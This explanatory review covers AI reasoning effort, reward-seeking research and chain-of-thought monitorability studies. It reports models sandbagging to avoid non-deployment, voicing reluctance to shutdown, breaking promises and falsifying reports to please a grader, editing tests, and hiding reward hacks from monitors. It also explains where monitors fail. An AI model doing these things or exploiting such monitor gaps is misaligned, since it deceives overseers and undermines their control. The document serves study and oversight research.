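Most users can't retrain a model, but they can set a hard cap on its tokens. The cap does more harm to models that tend to write more. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports the effect of lowering the cap from about 32,000 tokens to 16,000 on four sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 80% to 56% for Qwen-3.6-Plus, which had averaged 15,000 tokens, but by only one point for Gemini-3-Flash, which had averaged under 5,000.

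Many models use far fewer tokens than their caps allow. *ReasonLab* (2026) gave four models a budget of 8,192 reasoning tokens, and they used between 7% and 20% of it on average. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) capped Claude Opus 5 at either 32,000 or 4,000 tokens per request. The model typically used 420 tokens per turn under the 32,000 cap and 387 under the 4,000 cap, so the study treats the two settings as repeated samples of the same model.

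In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), one model questions another in a guessing game. At high effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash used 30,000 to 61,000 tokens thinking about a single move and reached the token limit before finishing its answer. Raising the limit didn't help, because the model used the extra tokens to think for longer. At medium effort, it beat the two other models in the study, which were both running at high effort.

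Developers can instead apply a length limit or target only during training. Shim and colleagues tested two models trained this way on the AIME problems. One had trained with a limit that was lowered in stages to 3,000 tokens, and the other with a target of 4,096. They averaged about 6,200 and 8,400 tokens, compared with 14,200 for the model they started from, with almost no loss of accuracy. The training made their responses shorter but did not teach them to keep to a particular length.

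### What the effort settings do

Developers' effort settings control reasoning even less precisely. Their names aren't comparable between companies, and sometimes two names mean the same thing. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on business data, notes that Kimi K3 treats "medium" as "high". In *ReasonLab*, GPT-5 still reasoned on 18% of questions at the setting meant to prevent reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such setting.

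A higher effort setting usually produces more reasoning, but the size of the increase and its benefit both vary widely. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tested this on organizing scattered information, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) on grading proofs, and *Claw-Eval* (2026) on a range of everyday agent tasks.

| Model and task | Change of setting | Tokens | Result |
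|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, organizing information | Raised to high | 12% more | No measurable change |
| GPT-5.4, agent tasks | Low to high | 2.3 times as many | 57.8% to 60.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, agent tasks | Low to high | 2.6 times as many | 32.3% to 55.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, grading proofs | Default to high | About 4 times as many | 84% agreement at both |

The proof-grading study concludes that the benefit of extra effort depends on the model and is negligible for Gemini. The benefit also seems to depend on the task, since the same Gemini model gained more than 23 points on the agent tasks. The two studies started from different settings, so the comparison is rough.

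Effort settings strongly affect performance on long, difficult work. Raising effort from low to the highest setting tested increased Claude Opus 5.5's score on *Argo-Bench* from 33% to 60% and GPT-6 Astra's from 33% to 52%. But more effort can reduce performance. *CLASHarness* (2026) gave ten models computer tasks with a limit of 20 steps. Going from low to high effort helped five models and made no clear difference to four. It cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's success rate from 13.5% to 3%, because the model got caught in repetitive reasoning and ran out of steps.

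In the same study, the models that reasoned most tended to succeed least, with a correlation of about −0.7. But half of them did better with more effort, so the correlation does not show that they should have reasoned less. Weaker models may need more reasoning to make any progress.

A similar caution applies to effort that ends in failure. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), failed attempts used 56% to 94% of each model's tokens on planning tasks. On one task that none of the ten models completed, Gemini 4 Argon used about 603,000 tokens before a cap of 640,000 prevented another round. Even an ideal agent would use many tokens on some problems it fails to solve, because it can't know the outcome in advance. To show that a model should have given up sooner, researchers would have to estimate its chance of success at each point and weigh that against the tokens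 needed to continue.

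## Experiments on whether reasoning effort and its training change behavior

Difficult cases can make a model reason for longer and also make it more likely to misbehave. Suppose a company reviews its AI agent's completed tasks. On 100 routine tasks, the agent averaged 500 tokens of reasoning and broke a rule twice. On 100 tasks where the rules got in the way of the work, it averaged 5,000 tokens and broke a rule 20 times. The conflict between the rules and the work could have caused both the longer reasoning and the additional violations.

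The company would learn more by running all 200 tasks at low effort and again at high effort. If the agent broke a rule on 11% of them both times, the length of its reasoning probably wasn't the cause. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the developer may have trained the model differently for each setting, and an instruction to "think harder" may lead the model to suspect a trick question.

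In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. They varied the length of reasoning either through prompts, using phrases from "don't think" to "ultrathink" along with a token limit, or through OpenAI's low, medium and high settings. They also collected five answers to each question without mentioning length and ranked them from shortest to longest.

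That ranking compares answers to the same question, but a model may write more because it is confused. On one set of questions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. This drop didn't appear when the researchers set the length.

### Where longer reasoning lowered accuracy

Each of those questions began with something like "You have an apple and an orange" and ended by asking how many fruits you have, so the answer was always two. The researchers inserted either irrelevant statements about probability or irrelevant computer code in between. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of the questions right without extended reasoning. As the researchers asked for more reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the probability statements and to about 80% with the code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 held steady with the probability statements and improved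 with the code. When models failed, they often considered the simple answer in their written reasoning and then went back to the distractions.

In another version, the question resembled a famous puzzle. For example, the model read that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and had to give the number of rooms. Models recognized the birthday paradox and began the usual calculation. Adding distractions made o3 more accurate, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognize.

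The researchers also had models predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, correlating at 0.73 with the real grades. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Changing the requested amount of reasoning therefore also changed which facts the predictions depended on. When the prompt included other students with their grades, the model relied more on study hours at every reasoning length, and the decline mostly disappeared. A few examples wouldn't have fixed the decline if the model had stopped trying to predict the grades, so it looks like a loss of competence.

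Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures. On several standard arithmetic tests, the same models stayed accurate however long they reasoned.

### Answers about being switched off

The study also included 15 sets of questions about AI safety. In one set, the model had to say whether it was comfortable with people switching it off. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the accepting answer 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% of the time with the most. o3's rate rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's stayed at about 71%.

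Without extended reasoning, Sonnet 4 usually denied having any sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning limit of about 1,000 tokens, it tended to discuss practical questions, such as whether it makes sense to keep a system that isn't useful. With a limit of about 16,000, it examined its own reactions at length and described "a deep reluctance", though it often questioned whether this was real or simulated.

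The longer reasoning included a consideration missing from the short answers, but it isn't clear which answer better represents the model. The quick denial may be a stock phrase from training, and the long introspection may imitate how people write when they examine their feelings. Neither answer shows what the model would do if someone tried to switch it off.

Gema and colleagues focused on this set because it had the clearest trend. Results on most of the other sets were flat or noisy, and with so many combinations of models and questions, a few trends could appear by chance. On questions about accepting correction, several models gave less desirable answers when they reasoned at all, but reasoning for longer made little further difference.

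### Separating attempts from successes

To test whether effort changes conduct, researchers would give an agent the same opportunity to break a rule at each effort level and record what it did. They need to count attempts separately from successes, because more effort also makes an agent more capable. Suppose an agent tries to cheat on 10% of its tasks at every level. If 50% of its attempts succeed at low effort and 90% succeed at high effort, successful cheating rises from 5% to 9% of tasks, although the agent is no more inclined to cheat.

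Higher effort could also reduce violations. The hospital's agent in the earlier example might need several more reasoning steps to realize that a table of birth dates and postcodes can identify patients. If it stopped handing over such tables at high effort, that would suggest it already cared about privacy but hadn't worked out what privacy required.

Whether an agent tries to cheat can depend on its competence, because it can't try a method it never discovers. To check this, researchers could describe the method to the agent at every effort level. If it then cheated equally often at each level, the extra effort had only helped it find the method.

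### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Reasoning effort can be adjusted after a model is trained, whereas training can change which considerations appear in its reasoning at every effort setting. One example is what will score well with the grader, the process that evaluates the model's work.

Researchers call a model reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which means scoring well through actions the developers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could fake its test results but decides not to because the grader would probably notice. This model is reward-seeking but isn't reward hacking. As long as the grader works properly, it behaves just like a model that wants to do the job honestly.

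To tell such models apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles, in which the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then compared the style of the code that both copies wrote for ordinary tasks.

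The researchers didn't put the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognize a test and choose what it thought the testers wanted. They also needed two conflicting preferences, because in early trials, models that learned only one party's preference tended to assume that the others shared it.

Let $p$ be how often a model uses a style when it believes that the grader wants that style and the developer wants the opposite, and let $q$ be how often it uses the same style when those beliefs are reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

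$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive number means the model agrees with the grader. The logarithm keeps the measure useful for styles that a model almost always or almost never uses, where the percentage can't change much.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please different parties: the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests.

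They then applied it to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law. The increase was large on some tests and uncertain on others. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

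The same method can test honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could finish the job only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did so, and the last column gives the difference on the logarithmic scale above.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference |
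|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents. It had apparently been behaving as if the grader rewarded finishing, and believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports.

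### What the o3 result leaves open

A model could side with the grader because it never thinks of the developers' wishes, or because it thinks of them and gives them less weight. Højmark and colleagues selected two transcripts that show one case of each. In the promise task, the late version recalled that the leadership insisted on honesty. It then considered whether the grader would accept an honest report of failure, concluded that the automatic tests would fail, and broke the promise. In a task about quotation marks, it recalled the grader's preference but not the leadership's. A reminder of the developers' wishes would probably have helped only in the quotation-mark task. Two selected transcripts can't show how common either pattern is.

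The measure also doesn't distinguish between a model that values a high score for its own sake and one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. A model could also learn to think about the grader without having any lasting goal, because doing so often leads to a better score in training. These possibilities predict different behavior when the score no longer matters. For example, a model that wanted a high score only to avoid modification would have no reason to seek one once the grader could no longer affect the model.

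An agent's behavior outside its training situations often reveals a goal that its developers didn't intend. In one well-known case, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 training sequences and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They point to salient features as a driver of what such agents pursue.

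Reasoning length could also explain the o3 trend. If later versions reason for longer, they have more chances to recall the invented documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and concluded that none adequately accounts for the change. They also point to the small changes in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. That evidence is a little weaker than it seems, because a model that had no preference between users and European law would show none however well it recalled the documents.

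The larger uncertainty is whether the trend holds for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to replicate the trend with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues needed many revisions to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could come from a poor setup. Training may also have affected Olmo differently. The o3 evidence comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks.

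Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. They compared each with the original model on a choice between two ways of writing a loop. The average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

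### How a habit of thought spreads in training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked the framework on several training pipelines.

A related approach borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level after one round of selection is

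$$\Delta \bar{s} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,s)}{\bar{w}}$$

In training, $s$ is 1 if an attempt at a problem has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. $w$ is the factor by which training makes that kind of attempt more common. The bars stand for averages, and the covariance $\operatorname{Cov}(w,s)$ is positive if attempts with the trait tend to have a higher $w$.

Suppose a model considers the grader in 20% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of successful attempts by 1.1 relative to failed ones, the average factor is 1.06 for attempts that consider the grader and 1.05 for the rest. One round raises the share of attempts that consider the grader from 20% to about 20.15%. If the difference in success persists, that share reaches 39% after 100 rounds and 81% after 300.

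The equation applies even if the trait doesn't cause the success. For example, attempts that consider the grader might also check for unusual inputs, and succeed because of that check. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulated agent whose reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. Traits positively correlated with that quality spread, and negatively correlated traits declined.

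How common a behavior is at the start also matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts the course of reinforcement learning from how often the model already shows a behavior and how much advantage the reward gives it. In a related formula, the reward rises faster when rewards vary more across attempts at the same problem. After the developers fitted one constant on a single run, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.79 with the gains across 318 runs. Changes in the reward also accurately predicted how far training would suppress misbehavior, so the same process can remove a bad habit if the reward disfavors it.

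*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates divided equally among several environments. Each environment has a local trick that becomes 2% stronger with every update there. The general habit of considering the grader helps in every environment, so it becomes 1% stronger with each of the 1,000 updates, but it starts out 1,000 times weaker than each trick. With two environments, each trick gets 500 updates and ends up about 950 times stronger than the general habit. With ten, each trick gets only 100 updates, and the general habit ends up almost three times as strong as any of the tricks.

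In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, adding enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, even if it starts out rarer.

But variety helps every general strategy, including careful checking and working out what the user wants. Wanting to help the user also scores well in most environments, and it competes with reward-seeking mainly where what the grader rewards differs from what the user wants. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to train copies of one model with the same amount of compute but different amounts of variety, then compare their reward-seeking on tasks new to all of them.

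Developers can also use reinforcement learning to encourage traits they want. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that called for truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and acceptance of correction, to see whether the good behavior carried over to situations outside the training. A reward-seeking model could do well on tests of these traits by guessing what the tests rewarded, so the contrastive test would be a useful check on these models too.

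### Does effort change goals?

Raising the effort setting doesn't change a model's parameters, and conclusions the model reaches during a long chain of thought don't carry over to a new conversation unless the system saves them. Sonnet 4's reluctance at 16,000 tokens is therefore better described as a tendency that long reasoning brings out, or produces for the length of one answer, than as a new goal. Training does change the parameters, so the shift in o3 carried over from one task to the next.

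The best evidence on reasoning effort is about competence. Longer reasoning helped on some tasks and hurt on others, sometimes by leading the model to focus on the wrong facts. The evidence that longer reasoning brings out unwelcome tendencies is much weaker. It comes mainly from one model's answers to one set of questions, and o3's answers to the same questions shifted slightly in the opposite direction.

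Agents that keep notes between tasks are a harder case, because a conclusion reached at high effort could guide later work at low effort. Researchers could test this by letting an agent reason at length about a rule, then giving it new tasks at low effort, both with and without its notes. If its behavior changed only when it had the notes, deleting them would undo the change.

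## Tests of whether overseers can read a model's reasoning

Some of the evidence about what models think about comes from their written reasoning, such as the transcript in which o3 broke its promise to a supervisor. These transcripts explain a model's behavior only if the written reasoning reflects what produced the behavior, and researchers have begun to measure how often it does.

### Measuring monitorability

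Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict relevant facts about a model's behavior from what the monitor can observe. The monitor may be a person, but it is usually another language model that reads the first model's reasoning, actions or both. OpenAI published a large study of monitorability in December 2025 as a paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), and a shorter summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*.

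Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model. If a model reasons openly in French, a monitor that doesn't understand French learns nothing from it. But a monitor doesn't need a complete record of the model's reasoning. One clear sign that an agent faked a test result is enough to catch it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability more broadly, as how well people can tell from any available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

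Guan and colleagues measure it as

$$\text{monitorability} = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases with the behavior, and the true negative rate is how often it clears cases without the behavior. Suppose an agent cheats on 100 tasks and works honestly on another 100. If the monitor flags 80 of the dishonest cases and clears 95 of the honest ones, its score is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero.

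This score doesn't depend on how often the model misbehaves, so researchers can compare a model that cheats often with one that rarely does. A monitor that is right 99% of the time on both honest and dishonest cases scores 0.98 in either situation. More familiar measures change with the rate of cheating. The same monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of cheating it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, is 0.99 if the model cheats on half of its tasks but only 0.66 if it cheats on 1% of them.

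Even with an excellent monitor, an overseer needs to know how common cheating is to judge how far to trust an alarm. If an agent cheats on 1% of 10,000 tasks, a monitor that catches 99% of cheating and wrongly flags 1% of honest tasks will raise 99 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

### Finding out what the model was really doing

To score a monitor, researchers need to know the right answer, but they can't look up what influenced a model. Guan and colleagues built 13 evaluations across 24 environments, using three designs that avoid this problem.

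In an intervention evaluation, researchers change one thing and see whether the model's behavior changes. In one example, the model answers cybersecurity questions, with or without a warning that it won't be deployed if it has advanced knowledge of the subject. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 questions right without the warning and 50 with it. About 30 of its 50 wrong answers are then due to the warning. Researchers can't tell which 30 from the answers alone, but they know roughly how many times a monitor should find the warning's influence in the reasoning. The influence was easy to find in one case because the model wrote, "So choose C to be wrong. Do it."

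A process evaluation uses problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a small number of theorems. Human experts list the solutions in advance. If the model gets the right answer, it presumably used one of them, and the monitor has to find evidence of it in the text. One model named the theorem it used. Another seemed to use the same theorem, but its text was too vague to show this clearly.

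The last design, which the researchers call an outcome-property evaluation, identifies the behavior from the result alone. For example, they give the model a programming task that is impossible to complete honestly. If its program passes the tests, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to predict this from the model's reasoning or actions.

The process evaluations come closest to testing whether an overseer can tell what a model is thinking about. They can confirm that a model used a theorem but not that it ignored one, because a model may deal with a consideration in its activations without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

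The intervention design has its own weakness. If the intervention barely changes a model's answers to a question, ordinary variation between attempts can hide the effect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) released most of the datasets, along with a filter that makes the scores less sensitive to such questions.

### Reasoning compared with actions

Monitors given only a model's reasoning did much better than those given only its actions and final answers. Monitors given everything generally did best. This held at every level of reasoning effort. OpenAI found that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable.

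Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Monitors generally scored low when they could see only short reasoning or only actions. A company that lowers the effort setting to save money may therefore also make its agents harder to oversee.

The monitors did very poorly on one evaluation, Scruples, which tests whether a user's suggestion leads the model to a wrong moral judgment and whether a monitor can detect that influence. Going along with a suggestion takes little calculation, so a model may not need to write about it. If that is why the monitors did poorly, they should also struggle to detect other choices that take only a step or two, such as deciding not to look into something.

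Larger models were generally better monitors, and reasoning models monitored better when they used more effort. In tests on OpenAI's o4-mini, extra effort by the monitor helped more when it could read o4-mini's reasoning than when it could see only the actions. This is encouraging for overseers who want to use a weaker model they trust to monitor a stronger one they don't.

The researchers also tried asking the model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The model could still see its earlier reasoning, and it reasoned again before replying. Giving this new reasoning to the monitor improved the scores, especially when the original reasoning was short. Giving the monitor only the reply helped less, so the model revealed more in its reasoning than in its replies. An overseer could ask such questions after the fact, and only in cases that seemed suspicious.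 However, the researchers tried only a few questions and call the results preliminary.

All of these scores come from artificial tests, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. The tests for misbehavior also need models that misbehave often enough to measure. As models misbehave less, researchers will have to rely more on tests of harmless behavior, such as a model's choice of theorem, and it isn't clear how well those tests predict whether a monitor would catch serious misconduct.

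### The monitorability tax

A larger network does more computation for every token it writes, so more of its thinking can take place in its activations. To see how this affects monitoring, OpenAI pretrained a series of models to predict text, using about 100 times as much computation for the largest as for the smallest. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. The researchers ran each model at several levels of effort and compared models at levels where they were about equally capable.

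A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. In a hypothetical case, a large model at low effort solves 70% of a company's tasks and has a monitorability score of 0.5, while a smaller model at high effort solves 68% and scores 0.7. If the company chooses the smaller model, it gives up two percentage points of performance and pays for more computation. OpenAI calls this sacrifice a "monitorability tax."

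The size of the tax is uncertain. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. The researchers measured capability on the same kinds of tasks they had used in training, so the smaller model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. They also didn't count the extra time a user would wait.

### Whether models can control what they write

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning depends on the model not tailoring the text to the reader. Researchers can't easily test whether a model would do this, because they would need one with its own reasons to mislead them. They instead measure chain-of-thought controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about what its written reasoning contains or looks like.

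In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test called CoT-Control. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing test with an instruction about the model's reasoning. The model might have to reason only in lowercase, avoid certain words relevant to the problem, or add a given word to every sentence of its reasoning.

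The researchers tested 13 models. The leading ones followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They generally understood the instruction, since they often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking it and then continued to do so. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance slightly.

Larger models had somewhat more control, but all models had less when they reasoned for longer. Some of that decline could arise simply because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that follows the instruction in 99% of its sentences will get through 10 sentences without a mistake 90% of the time, but through 200 sentences only 13% of the time. The decline would still help overseers, because a model would also have to avoid every mistake to keep something out of a long chain of thought.

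The reported range also depends on which models the researchers tested. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has much stronger control over its reasoning than other models, including newer ones. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because CoT-Control didn't exist yet. OpenAI has since said it will report controllability for each of its new leading models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

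### Leaving words out and adding them

In October 2026, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis questioned whether a single controllability score is useful in *The First Few Tokens Matter*. They distinguished instructions to leave something out, such as a particular word, from instructions to add something or change the style, such as numbering the sentences or writing in Spanish.

Across 12 models, those that were good at one kind of addition or style change tended to be good at the others (average correlation 0.61). Models that did well on one of the two tests of leaving things out also tended to do well on the other (correlation 0.74). But skill at leaving things out was negatively correlated with skill at adding or restyling (average correlation −0.29), so a model that does well on one kind of instruction may do poorly on the other.

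The researchers then compared these skills with monitorability, using some of the evaluations that Guan and colleagues built. The table gives the correlations for two of them. A negative correlation means models with more of that skill tended to be harder to monitor.

| What the monitor had to detect | Adding or restyling | Leaving out a word | Avoiding the first person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which theorems a model used on physics questions | 0.29 to 0.74 | −0.55 | −0.37 |
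| Whether a hint influenced a model's answer | 0.01 to 0.43 | −0.35 | −0.13 |

The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A model that can avoid a word might also be able to avoid mentioning a fact, whereas numbering sentences hides nothing. However, with 12 models, a correlation of 0.59 or stronger in either direction arises by chance about one time in twenty, and the researchers calculated dozens of correlations. On Scruples, every skill correlated positively with monitorability, but most models scored so low there that their ranking means little.

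Van Deventer and colleagues also found a reason to be less reassured by low scores. Many of the instructions apply from the first word of the reasoning, and models nearly always begin the same way. Qwen3-32B, for example, gave "Okay" a 99.89% probability of being its first word, and still gave it 99.40% when the prompt contained an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write in capitals. On four of the tasks, about 98% of the failures happened at the first word.

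A model that fails in this way has a fixed opening, but it may still be able to leave out something important 50 sentences later. The March scores may therefore understate how much control models have over the parts of their reasoning that matter to a monitor. The researchers recommend separately reporting the scores for leaving things out. A model that can omit what it chooses but can't write in Spanish is a greater concern than one with the opposite abilities, even if their average scores are the same.

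### Solving harder problems without writing

A model that completes its reasoning in its activations doesn't need to control what it writes. Researchers measure this unwritten reasoning by having models answer difficult questions without writing any steps.

By the end of 2026, the results were much less reassuring than a year earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that it was more capable than earlier models but could be harder to monitor. AISI tested Astra on mathematics problems, rating each by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes without writing any steps. The limit for earlier models had been about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

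AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still had trouble keeping it out when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, which agrees with the March finding about longer reasoning. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on AISI's tests, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI had warned in May that this was likely without effective intervention.

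The 40-minute figure measures how hard the problems are, not how much thinking Astra did. A student might spend most of the 40 minutes on calculations or false starts that a model can skip because it recognizes the type of problem. The result also comes from mathematics, where answers are short and models have had a lot of practice, so it doesn't show that Astra could plan a 40-minute programming task in its activations.

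But the result weakens the argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models would probably have to write out their most harmful plans. A model can still work out only so much without writing, but that limit has risen a lot, and the argument applies only to plans that exceed it. Earlier models may have needed writing to work out a plan that would take a person ten minutes to think through, but Astra may not.

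### Why unwritten reasoning is increasing

In November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the stages of a model's development affect unwritten reasoning and controllability. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining reasoned better without writing. Some changes to the network's design also improved unwritten reasoning.

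Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the actual next tokens the probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, its perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big)$$

A model that gives two tokens the probabilities 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, which means it predicts them as well, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

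A plausible reason for the link is that text often states a result without the working, as when a book gives the answer to a multiplication. To predict that answer, a model has to do the multiplication in its activations, so learning to predict such text gives it practice at reasoning without writing.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two go together, and calls on all leading developers to publish how they are related in their own models, as OpenAI has done. This would help outsiders predict how hard a new model will be to monitor. A correlation between models isn't proof of cause, though, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer. If perplexity is the cause, the problem will be hard to avoid, since lowering perplexity is the whole aim of pretraining.

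According to draganover, GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes the text through some of its layers several times before producing the next token. Looping allows a model to do more unwritten reasoning than its number of layers would otherwise permit.

Pachocki and colleagues acknowledge that unwritten reasoning and controllability are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. A model could be very good at both and still write down everything a monitor needs. They still expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

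### Conflicting results on reinforcement learning

OpenAI's studies seem to disagree about what reinforcement learning does to a model's reasoning.

| Study | What it measured | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025 | Monitorability | Two large runs on OpenAI's own models | Rose early on, then changed little |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Controllability | One run on a small open model, using mathematics | Fell to less than a tenth |
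| Pachocki and colleagues, November 2026 | Controllability | Reinforcement learning and data written by other models | Can rise |

The December study measured something different from the other two. A model can gain control over its reasoning without using that control to leave anything out, so monitorability can stay stable while controllability rises or falls.

The March and November studies measure the same thing, but their results don't contradict each other, because reinforcement learning could lower controllability in one model and raise it in another. The difference most likely comes from the training data. The model in the March study, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, where following an instruction about writing style would earn no reward. Training on a wider range of tasks can reward a model for following instructions, and this skill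 could carry over to its reasoning.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, which followed several families of models through reinforcement learning, offers some support for this explanation. Monitorability sometimes rose early in training, as in OpenAI's December study, but this depended strongly on the data. Varied data and instruction-following data were especially important. The support is only indirect, because the paper studied monitorability and the explanation is about controllability.

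The fixed openings that Van Deventer and colleagues found could also contribute to a fall in scores. If training on mathematics leads a model to begin every answer the same way, its score would fall sharply even if it could still control the rest of its reasoning. Researchers could check this by training copies of one model on different data and measuring at each stage how well they follow instructions that apply only to later reasoning.

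*predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought* notes that models learned to hide their reasoning in some earlier experiments, while in others the reasoning stayed readable, and presents a framework for predicting which will happen. Hiding is a particular risk when developers reward or penalize the reasoning itself.

Google measured this on a small training run that was not part of any released model, and Cheng quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. When the grader could see the model's reasoning, the share of reward hacks that the reasoning left out rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. OpenAI has committed to not training the reasoning of its leading models directly in this way.

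### Training reasoning to be informative

Developers who want readable reasoning therefore can't simply reward a model for getting a monitor's approval. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues proposed a reward that depends only on how much the reasoning reveals about the output that follows. It involves no monitor and no judgment about whether the behavior is good.

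For each question $x$, the model makes $n$ attempts, each with a chain of thought $z_i$ and an output $o_i$. The reward for attempt $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log p(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(o_i \mid x, z_k)\Big)\right]$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the other attempts. Suppose there are two attempts, and the first output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the term in brackets is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the output is equally likely after both, the term is zero. A chain of thought that says only "let me consider this carefully" could precede any output, so it earns nothing.

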